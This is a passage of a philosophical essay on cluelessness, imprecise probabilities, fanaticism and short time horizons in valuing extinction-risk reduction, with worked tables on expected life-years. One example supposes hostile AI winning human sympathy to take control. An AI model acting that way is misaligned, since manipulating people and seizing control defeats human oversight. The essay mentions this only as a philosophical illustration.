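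Cluelessness means having no adequate ground for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates it with Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that when they were both boys, he saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that even trivial acts have large, unforeseeable effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, whose acts have consequences for thousands of years.

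These effects almost certainly don't all cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The total will be about 80 units away from zero on average, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But according to Greaves, their contributions to expected value do cancel. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they make no difference to the choice. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

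Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect an act to have good long-run effects, specific reasons of a different kind to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is bednets. Saving children may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Foreign money for health services may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so we have no grounds for assuming that they cancel out.

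Efforts to prevent extinction have the same structure. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) takes several examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals may weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens may help prevent a pandemic or help someone build a weapon. Even publicising a catastrophic risk may give ideas to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

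### A set of probabilities instead of one

If the evidence doesn't determine a single probability, perhaps a rational person shouldn't settle on one. Greaves explores the idea that such a person has imprecise credences, which a set of probability functions can represent. Each function assigns a definite probability to every relevant possibility, and the set contains every function consistent with the evidence. An act then has an expected value under each function.

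To see how this affects the case for preventing extinction, suppose that 10^16 more people will live if humanity survives this century, and that a measure raises the chance of survival by one in a million. Suppose also that these people's lives will be either good on average or bad by the same amount. If g is the probability that they will be good, the expected value of the future given survival is (2g − 1) × 10^16 good lives. Finally, suppose that our evidence permits any value of g from 40% to 80%.

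| Probability that the future is good | Expected value of the future, in good lives | Expected value of the measure, in good lives |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 × 10^15 | −2 billion |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 × 10^15 | 2 billion |
| 80% | 6 × 10^15 | 6 billion |

The measure also spares people now alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the catastrophe, which saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. That would outweigh the negative figure only if g were less than 0.00004 percentage points below 50%. A larger future doesn't help, because with 10^24 lives every figure in the table, including the negative one, is a hundred million times larger.

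The verdict, if there is one, depends on the decision rule. Mogensen uses the maximality rule, which ranks one act above another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks above it. By this rule, the measure in the example is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, so a person who cares only about the total good may do either.

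One alternative to the maximality rule is to pick the act whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example, that would mean rejecting the measure, because its lowest expected value is minus two billion lives. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism. But he concedes that the maximality rule has faults too, and describes a problem that the philosopher Adam Elga devised. A first bet pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and a second bet has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Yet if your credence in the claim ranges from, say, 30% to 70%, each bet has a negative expected value on some probability function in your set, so the maximality rule lets you decline both, one after the other. Mogensen claims only that nobody has found a clearly better rule, not that this one is correct.

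The case for imprecision is that a precise figure such as 60% would be arbitrary. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes the more basic objection that the imprecise view faces the same worry. It is unclear why the range in the example should start at 40%, and a small change in the starting point can change the result. A range from 49% to 80% gives no verdict, while a range from 51% to 80% makes the measure worth at least 200 million lives. Carr proposes instead that we be uncertain about what we ought to believe. If we gave equal weight to every figure between 40% and 80%, the average would be 60% and the measure would be worth two billion lives. Kollin and colleagues reply that these weights are as arbitrary as the probabilities they are supposed to replace. I think each side is right that the other's numbers are arbitrary, so the decision depends on whether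 the evidence permits a probability below 50%.

### Would humanity's survival be good?

Parfit left open whether the future will be good. In the last book he published in his lifetime, he said only that our descendants might make it very good. David Benatar is much more pessimistic. He holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life, because of the suffering that lives contain. Even people who disagree with Benatar can worry about a smaller number of terrible futures, such as one in which a permanent tyranny inflicts suffering on an enormous scale.

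Other doubts arise because most estimates of future lives leave out animals and digital minds. Kruus notes that many writers think farmed animals have lives worse than not existing, and that most people who study the welfare of wild animals think they experience more suffering than enjoyment. If people take animals with them when they settle other planets, human happiness may be a small part of total welfare. Digital minds could outnumber both humans and animals. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, or what their lives would be like if they were. A society that regards animals as resources might well treat useful digital minds the same way.

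If humanity goes extinct, something else may take its place. Another species on Earth might develop a civilisation, or one from elsewhere might settle the space we would have used. The loss from extinction would then be only the difference in value between the two futures. A 30% chance of an equally good successor would reduce the expected loss by 30%, which can't make extinction better than survival, but a successor that treated other minds better than we would could. If AI kills everyone, the successor may be the AI itself. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, finds it unclear whether human settlement of space would be better than settlement by machines with different goals.

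Optimists can appeal to history. People live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of infectious disease, and Peter Singer has argued that moral concern has widened from the tribe to all of humanity. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that many people want others to flourish and few want suffering for its own sake, so greater power should produce more good than harm. They also point out that a wiser humanity could choose not to settle space if it concluded that doing so would be a mistake, while extinction would remove any chance to reconsider. And measures against extinction often promote peace and cooperation, which would improve the future even if humanity was going to survive anyway.

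These are real reasons to put the probability of a good future above one half. But factory farming weakens the argument from motives, because it causes a great deal of suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. The chance to change course also helps least in the worst futures, where the people or machines in charge don't care about those who suffer.

Kruus doubts that we can learn anything about the distant future from such reasons. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political and economic predictions declined towards chance after about five years, and notes that even population and climate projections stop within about 130 years. Under what he calls strong axiological cluelessness, we know nothing about the value of the far future and should give equal probabilities to its being good and its being bad. Its expected value is then zero, so preventing extinction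 is worth only the remaining lives of people alive today, about 4 × 10^11 years in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10^16 years, so a year of life from their biosecurity programme becomes 25,000 times as expensive, and the lowest of their six cost estimates rises from $0.13 to about $3,100. Kruus says that one of the six is still below the $100 a year of the best global health charities, but by his figures none is.

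However, poor forecasts don't show that good and bad futures are equally likely. A probability of exactly 50% is a precise claim, and it would be justified only if the considerations on each side were symmetrical, as in simple cluelessness. Rising living standards, which suggest a good future, and factory farms, which suggest a bad one, aren't symmetrical in this way. This kind of ignorance supports a range of probabilities around 50% better than it supports exactly 50%.

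Whether the programme beats the health charities depends partly on how much more likely a good future is than a bad one. Kruus spreads probability evenly over futures that range from wholly good to wholly bad, then shifts it towards the good ones. He concludes that a 50.1% chance of a net-positive future is enough for the programme to beat the health charities on four of the six estimates. Using the same formula, I find that 50.1% brings only the most favourable estimate near $100, at about $125, and that four estimates don't fall below $100 until the chance reaches about 81%. So, assuming 10^16 years of life, the comparison is much more sensitive to pessimism than Kruus says.

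### Outcomes nobody has listed

So far the example has assumed that we know what the possibilities are. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. This person would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be in a similar position. Decision theorists use the term "conscious unawareness" for knowing that there are relevant possibilities we haven't thought of.

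The usual remedy is to add a "catch-all" to the list, a single entry for everything else that might happen. Greaves and MacAskill think this is enough, since an entry for unknown possibilities can have a probability and a value like any other. DiGiovanni replies that we have almost no basis for those numbers. Suppose the possibilities we know of have a combined probability of 90%, and a measure does one unit of good on average if one of them is true. If its average effect under the catch-all could be anywhere from −20 to +20 units, its overall expected value could be anywhere from −1.1 to +2.9.

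The possibilities that occur to us are not a random sample, so we can't assume that the unknown ones resemble them, the way pollsters assume that the people they didn't ask resemble those they did. DiGiovanni suggests that people who like to act may think more readily of ways their projects could succeed, while cautious people think of ways they could fail. What occurs to us also depends on our friends, our reading and chance. When we discover a new objection to a project, we should presumably become more pessimistic about the objections we haven't discovered, but it is hard to say by how much.

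Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't remove the difficulty, because each category still covers many different worlds. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. It might prevent a moral atrocity, or it might help hostile AI win human sympathy and take control. Even after we specify how easy it is to detect consciousness and how cooperative AI systems are, we can't say which effect would be larger. DiGiovanni concludes that the impartial good alone gives us no reason to prefer any strategy to any other.

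This conclusion is so general that it's hard to believe. It implies that the total good gives us no reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. Duties not to kill would still forbid starting it, since DiGiovanni's claim concerns only the impartial good, but most people think the consequences count against it too. And the premise that the catch-all permits almost any value is itself a judgement. Our record of overlooking important possibilities shows that the range should be wide, but not that it must include zero for every act.

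### Can one decline to give a number?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that imprecise probabilities might be reasonable, but deny that any plausible amount of imprecision defeats the argument for longtermism. They don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives, compared with 100 lives on their restricted estimate. They admit that this is less clear than the corresponding claim about a single precise credence. Kollin and colleagues call Greaves and MacAskill's confidence unjustified, given how AI safety work might backfire.

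Greaves and MacAskill have a better answer to doubts about whether the future will be good. If AI might permanently establish a bad civilisation, many beings will exist whether or not it does, and improving their lives is good even if the average future is worse than no future. This supports longtermism but not the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. They also suggest funding research now so that later decisions can rest on better evidence. That makes sense if research can narrow the range of probabilities, though it will take a long time to learn whether life in the far future is good.

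Chappell objects that people who won't put a number on a consideration end up ignoring it, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. People often do behave this way. A donor who says the far future is unknowable and then buys bednets has acted as if all the possible far-future effects cancelled out.

But the maximality rule doesn't give far-future effects zero weight. If it did, the smallest near-term advantage would decide between two acts, and bednets would clearly beat granting wishes to sick children. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which at the time could achieve something as good as saving a child's life for between $757 and $3,197, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each wish. Bednets might raise the risk of extinction very slightly, for example through their effects on population, and even a minuscule change in that risk would outweigh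 the lives saved. If some probability function in the set implies this, then under the rule a donor who cares only about the total good has no reason to prefer the nets. Near-term charities therefore face the objection too, even though their immediate effects are easy to measure.

Mogensen applies the same reasoning to work to reduce extinction risk and doubts that it would be obligatory, because the evidence that it succeeds is so poor. He admits that he can't prove the set of probabilities must be wide enough to support these conclusions and relies on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, are correct, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

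Greaves has doubts of her own, because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. We don't usually think that people facing these choices have nothing to go on. They use their judgement and accept that it is partly arbitrary. Either donors should do the same, or complex cluelessness doesn't explain why their situation feels so much worse.

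### Setting aside what we can't judge

Most people would still say the donor should buy the nets. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this by "bracketing", which means basing a decision on the effects we can judge and setting the others aside. They illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's case. The nets bring a benefit of 10 to one child, and the wish brings a benefit of 1 to another. Future people lose 100 if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of buying nets could be anything from −60 to 15, so neither is better overall. If we set aside the effects on future people, buying nets is better because it brings a benefit of 10 rather than 1.

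The simplest version of bracketing leaves out each person for whom we can't tell which act is better, and this can lead us to choose an act that is certain to do less good in total. For example, act A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 units to either Ben or Cleo, while act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of the two A would not benefit. We have no idea which of them would benefit from which act. Since we can't tell which act is better for Ben or for Cleo, we leave both out and choose A for Ann's sake, even though A always produces 11 units in total and B always produces 20.

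Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so this version recommends B. In the donation case, it is the two children, so this version still recommends the nets.

Even the better version of bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with A below B, B below C and C below A. Kollin and colleagues propose extra rules to stop this from leading people through a series of choices that leaves them worse off without any gain. They concede that their approach may not always recommend gathering information when it seems that one should. The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a deeper objection. When we can't tell which of two acts is better for future people, the acts aren't tied in that respect, so a small benefit to someone else needn't settle which is better overall. Kollin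 and colleagues reply that this assumes the view of reasons they reject. But they defend bracketing mainly because it gives the intuitive answer about bednets, and someone who trusts that intuition could equally take it as evidence that our credences about the far future aren't so imprecise.

If we accept bracketing, it generally favours near-term effects, as Kollin and colleagues say, but it doesn't eliminate the case for preventing extinction. In the earlier example, setting future generations aside removes the range from −2 billion to 6 billion and leaves the 8,000 expected lives of people already alive. Bracketing also doesn't exclude everything after a particular date, since we can be clueless about an effect next year and fairly confident of a later one. Deflecting an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 50 years clearly benefits the people it would otherwise kill. Dismantling nuclear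 weapons might make a war within a decade more or less likely, and if we can't tell which, bracketing gives us no reason to do it, even for the sake of people living now.

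## Should very small probabilities carry full weight?

Suppose someone overcame these doubts and knew the exact, tiny chance that a donation will save humanity. Expected value reasoning multiplies that chance by the size of the future, however small the chance is. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate where this can lead with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The second option saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first, but if you choose it, you will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone.

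Philosophers call the view behind such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a probability ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because V only has to exceed v/ε. The total view sets no such limit. Greaves and MacAskill consider reliance on fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

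### A chain of trades

The main argument for fanaticism doesn't assume expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present it as a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

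If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, you have to give up transitivity or accept what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability.

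Wilkinson concedes that some people will find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism, but doesn't trust the intuition behind that choice. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. But this finding also weakens the argument from the chain, because more than 36,000 of the devil's 50,000 swaps take place at odds below 1 in a million, where our sense of a good bargain should be just as unreliable.

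Another of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments avoids this problem. A machine will save 1,000 lives if a certain raffle ticket wins, which has a 10% chance of happening. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. One adjustment to the machine means that, if the ticket wins, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. A second changes those numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every adjustment was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong. Each one does look like an improvement, because once the ticket has won, it gives a 99% chance of saving ten times as many people against a 1% chance of saving one fewer. That comparison is the same whether the ticket had a 10% chance of winning or one in a trillion.

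Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that it ranks any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. Wilkinson gives the example of choosing whether to spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save a life or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might sustain infinitely many happy minds in the distant future. A fanatic has to fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. The same reasoning could draw money away from asteroid surveys and pandemic preparedness, unless keeping humanity alive is the best way to reach an infinite good.

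### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) models a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. One funds public health programmes in poor countries and provides 10,000 healthy years of life, which serve as the unit of value. The other, which might fund research on pandemics, slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The far future in his model begins after those thousand years.

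The benefit of survival lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or civilisation might have taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that the benefit lasts t years is then e^(−rt), and the expected value of the $1 million is

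p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the probability of survival, vₑ the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, vₛ the value of a year of civilisation around one other star, and n(t) the number of stars settled by time t. The integral runs from the start of the far future until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years.

Tarsney mostly chooses parameters that are unfavourable to longtermism. To estimate p, he assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, the probability of success would rise by at least one percentage point. That is about 10^16 hours of work, and $1 million buys 20,000 hours, so p is 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes that the Earth supports six billion people, that each other star supports 300 million on average, and that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

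n(t) grows with the cube of time while settlers are still filling the Milky Way. The integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, where r is the rate of nullifying events, so making these events ten times rarer makes the benefit from space settlement about 10,000 times larger. If humanity stays on Earth, the same change makes the benefit at most ten times larger.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value with space settlement | Value if humanity stays on Earth |
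|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 × 10^12 | 1.2 |

Public health has a value of 1 on this scale. If humanity settles space, preventing extinction is worth more than public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century, the figure Thorstad disputes. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about one in 80 million per year. Tarsney points out that the chance of another intelligent species evolving here might alone exceed that.

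The second threshold depends heavily on the very low value used for p. If p were 10^-10, so that $1 million raised the probability of survival by that much, and a future civilisation on Earth were worth a hundred times as much as today's, preventing extinction would be better for any r below 0.006 per year, or about a 45% risk per century. That value of p is not unreasonably high. Tarsney calculates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures imply a p between 6.4 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10, and that an estimate by Benjamin Todd implies 10^-7.

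Tarsney then averages over uncertainty about the future, as Chappell recommends. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one in 1,000 chance, or to give less than a one in 1,000 chance to r being one in a million or lower if settlement happens. Using just these two credences, preventing extinction is 47 times as good as public health, even with his lowest p. If he adds a one in a million credence that settlers will surround stars with computers running happy minds, and a 1% credence that they will travel at 80% of the speed of light, the figure rises to 1.6 × 10^11.

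But nearly all of the 47 units come from cases in which the $1 million saves humanity and both favourable assumptions are true, which has a probability of 2 × 10^-14 × 10^-6, or 2 × 10^-20. Tarsney measures this kind of dependence by asking how much probability one would have to ignore at each extreme, best and worst, before public health became the better choice. He suggests that the answer could be 10^-18 or less, but on more favourable assumptions 10^-8 or more. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

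The gap between 10^-18 and 10^-8 comes largely from p. Tarsney deliberately sets p too low, at 2 × 10^-14, by assuming that a dollar spent today, when few people work on these risks, achieves no more than the average dollar would if all of humanity worked on them. The smallest probabilities in the model therefore show how pessimistic someone can be and still get a longtermist result from expected value reasoning, but they are poor estimates of the chance that a real donation helps.

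### Thresholds, ceilings and risk aversion

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Later writers have proposed very different thresholds. Condorcet set his at about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at one in two quadrillion. The highest is twenty billion times the lowest, and Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists arbitrariness among the main objections to ignoring small probabilities.

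The rule also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a factory is certain to kill one of the ten million people living nearby, but nobody knows which one. Each person's risk is one in ten million, so if we consider each possible death separately, Borel's threshold lets us ignore them all. *Against the de minimis principle* argues more generally that such rules either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, including the certain death of a person, or require information that ordinary people don't have.

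Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This fixes the problem with the factory, because "somebody dies" is now a certainty however we divide that outcome up. But it still creates a sharp cutoff. If the slice is one in a million, a prize with a probability just below that can only break ties, so a trivial benefit with a probability just above it is better than any such prize, however large.

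Another approach is to cap the value of good outcomes. Suppose the utility of an outcome with N happy lives is N/(N + 10^12), which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it. Starting from zero lives, a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives is then about as good as saving a million lives for certain, even though its expected value is ten billion lives. Raising 10^16 to 10^24 or 10^52 makes almost no difference.

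But the ranking now depends on lives that nobody can affect. If astronomers discovered that ten trillion happy people had once lived in a distant galaxy, N would start at 10^13, and the same long shot would become about eleven times as good as saving the million. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, after Parfit's complaint that some moral theories would require us to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. A ceiling is even harder to defend for bad outcomes, because it implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, more of it hardly matters.

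The philosopher Lara Buchak's version of risk aversion is a gentler response, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that it doesn't avoid fanaticism unless utility also has a ceiling. It adjusts the probabilities so that an option's worse outcomes get extra weight. For example, we might square the probability of getting the better of two outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives then counts as 10,000 lives instead of ten billion. But the same chance of 10^24 lives still counts as a trillion, and the figure keeps growing without limit as the number of lives increases.

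Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion strengthens their case, because a cautious person wants to avoid outcomes like extinction. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and going on to a good future, which the same squaring rule reduces to 81%. A donation that raises the 90% by one in a million raises the 81% by 1.8 in a million, so it counts for 1.8 times its expected value. But if we treat the donation as a separate gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the rule divides its value by a million. The result depends on whether we apply the rule to the fate of the world or to the difference that one donor makes.

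Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about the state of the world when they discuss ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Their argument is persuasive for risk aversion too, because the people who might die in a catastrophe have no interest in whether a particular donor gets credit for preventing it.

Tarsney also starts from the state of the world, but reaches a less definite result. He proposes that rationality requires us to choose a long shot over a safe option only if the long shot is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some level. Many long shots pass this test because we are very uncertain how much value the world contains regardless of our choice. Roughly, we must choose an enormous prize with probability p over a sure gain of s if p is greater than s divided by the width of the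 middle half of our estimates of that value. If p is 2 × 10^-14 and the sure gain is one unit, the middle half has to span more than 5 × 10^13 units, about as much as today's population would produce in 80 million years. Tarsney isn't sure that our uncertainty is that great, so a utilitarian might be free to choose either option.

### One donation or a whole society's effort

Greaves and MacAskill's main reply to the charge of fanaticism is that the probabilities aren't that small. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more, well below the 1–10% typical of expert surveys. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes, so the spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting one. That is ten times Borel's threshold and about equal to Condorcet's. Cycling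 35 miles or driving 500 carries a smaller risk of death, about one in a million, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or seat belt.

These figures are guesses, and the comparison works only for large sums. A $10,000 donation that achieved its proportional share would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. (Greaves and MacAskill's text has $10 billion here instead of $1 billion, which would make the chance one in 100 billion.) They find hardly any everyday decisions that depend on odds this small. The nearest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They allow that the probabilities may be too small to matter for an individual's decisions but not for a society's, though they suspect our intuitions about very small probabilities are wrong.

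It would be odd if the two cases differed, because 100,000 people who each give $10,000 raise the full $1 billion. Under a threshold of one in a million, each person's donation is worthless, but a government's spending of $1 billion on the same work may be well worth it. The threshold therefore leads to conflicting conclusions about the same money, depending on who counts as the decision-maker.

Monton argues from the individual's point of view. Expected value is a good guide for someone who takes many similar gambles, because the results average out, but each of us lives only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, which is concerned with how the world goes, because countless people's decisions affect the world. If they all maximise expected value, even very long shots will eventually succeed.

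This reply works better for independent gambles than for extinction. The 100,000 donors are all betting on the same event, so their money succeeds or fails together, and there is a 99.999% chance that it makes no difference. More donors raise the probability of success only while their money keeps reducing the risk. Still, pooling the donations removes the conflict between the donor and the government, since each donor can ask whether the shared project is worth funding and then contribute a share.

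Pooling doesn't help with another small probability, the chance that humanity, once saved, goes on to a vast future. The table assumes this chance is 1%. Averting extinction has astronomical value only if that future follows, so the probability of the astronomical payoff is the probability of averting extinction multiplied by 1%.

| Spending | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Chance of averting it and reaching a vast future |
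|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^-5 | 10^-7 |
| $10,000, as a share of that | 10^-10 | 10^-12 |
| $1 million (Tarsney's lower bound) | 2 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-16 |

Even the $1 billion programme's probability now falls below Borel's threshold, though it is still far above Monton's. Only Tarsney's figure falls below both. People alive at the time benefit as soon as the catastrophe is averted, so only the middle column matters for them.

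The result changes again if we look at the fate of the world. Suppose we use tail discounting to ignore the best possible outcomes for humanity, up to a total probability of one in a million, and the worst outcomes up to the same total. If a vast future has a 1% chance, nearly all of that chance still counts, and so does nearly all of the effect of a $10,000 donation that raises the chance by one in a trillion. If a vast future has only a one in ten million chance, we ignore it entirely, and it adds almost nothing to the value of even a programme that eliminated all risk of extinction this century.

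## How much is lower extinction risk worth if only the next 75 years count?

Extinction would destroy an enormous number of years of life even if humanity had no vast future to lose. To estimate how many, we can use a bounded horizon, which counts effects only up to a fixed date. Here that date is the end of 2100, 75 years after the start of 2026. The 75-year figure is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have argued for it in particular, and writers who leave out the far future usually speak of 2050, 2100 or the next hundred years. It is convenient because it is about as long as one lifetime and the United Nations' population projections stop in 2100.

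### Years of life up to 2100

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Adding up the yearly projections for 2026 to 2100, as listed in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), gives 733 billion life-years (about 7.3 × 10^11), where a life-year is one year lived by one person. That is an average of 9.8 billion people for 75 years, or ten billion whole lives at the present life expectancy of 73.3 years.

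Suppose a measure lowers the probability of extinction by one basis point, or one hundredth of a percentage point. If that extinction would otherwise happen immediately, the measure is worth 73 million life-years in expectation, or a million lives. If we instead count Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, the same reduction is worth a million times as much.

Few of the dangers people worry about are that immediate, and an extinction in 2060 would destroy only the life-years after 2060. If the extinction is equally likely to come at any time in the 75 years, it destroys about 378 billion life-years on average. This is slightly more than half of the total, because more people will be alive in the later years. Reducing the risk by one basis point is then worth 38 million life-years, or about 500,000 lives.

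The population projection may be too high, but correcting it would change the total little. The UN now expects about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade ago, a change of 6%. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect the population to peak much earlier and lower, at nine billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究* (红星新闻, 2026). If it then fell steadily to seven billion by 2100, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^11 life-years, 15% less than on the UN's figures. By comparison, the depopulation path that Geruso and Spears describe reduces Bostrom's 10^16 lives to fewer than 30 billion.

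### Counting only people alive today

More than half of the 733 billion life-years belong to people who do not exist yet. Counting only the next 75 years therefore doesn't avoid the dispute in population ethics about whether it is a loss if people never come to exist. Someone who thinks it is not a loss would count fewer life-years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which comes to 3.3 × 10^11 life-years for 8.3 billion people. He gets 40 by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. This is probably too low, because life expectancy at birth is lowered by people who die before 30. GeoRank's *Life expectancy* gives a 30-year-old another 48 years. But even if everyone had 48 years left, the total would rise only to 4.0 × 10^11.

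An earlier estimate, from Lewis (2018) in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, is lower still at 247 billion life-years. It assumes that 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38, would each live another 32.5 years. A reader replied with a model of extinction before 2050 that gave almost the same total, because it assumed 9.8 billion people would die and each lose 25 years of healthy life.

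The timing of the extinction matters more on this count, because everyone now alive will gradually die of other causes anyway. Suppose today's population shrinks steadily to zero over 80 years, which also gives an average of 40 remaining years each. If extinction is equally likely at any time in the next 75 years, each person would then lose about 14 years on average.

| Who counts | Life-years at stake | One basis point, if extinction would come at once | One basis point, if it is equally likely at any time to 2100 |
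|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lives before 2101 | 7.3 × 10^11 | 73 million life-years | 38 million life-years |
| Only people alive today | 3.3 × 10^11 | 33 million life-years | 12 million life-years |

As Lewis points out, counting only people who exist now implies a short horizon without anyone having to choose a date. It also makes the same protection worth less if it comes ten years later, since some of the people it would have saved will have died and people born since don't count.

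That is hard to accept for a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years, because its victims would be as real as its maker. A less restrictive view counts the deaths of everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, but not the loss of the generations who would have followed them. This makes a large difference for an extinction in 2076, because about 70% of those killed would have been born after today if today's population dwindles steadily.

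### Later dangers and longer horizons

Preventing one extinction saves all the years up to 2100 only if nothing else kills everyone first. Let h be the yearly risk from all other dangers. The chance that humanity is still alive after t years is e^(−ht), and the average of this chance over a horizon of T years is

(1 − e^(−hT))/(hT).

This is the factor by which the other dangers reduce the total if the population is constant. A yearly risk of 0.2% amounts to about 18% per century, close to Ord's one in six, and over 75 years it gives a factor of 0.93. A risk of 2% a year means that humanity has only a 14% chance of surviving a century, and even then the factor is 0.52. (With the UN's growing population the second figure falls to about 0.50, because more of the life-years come late.)

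If we also assume that the extinction we hope to prevent could come at any time up to 2100, reducing extinction risk by a basis point is worth 34 million life-years at the lower risk and 15 million at the higher one. The 15 million figure, the lowest of these estimates, is about a fifth of the original 73 million.

The same risks do far more damage to a long horizon. Here are the expected life-years for a constant population of ten billion:

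| Horizon | No other risk | 0.2% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
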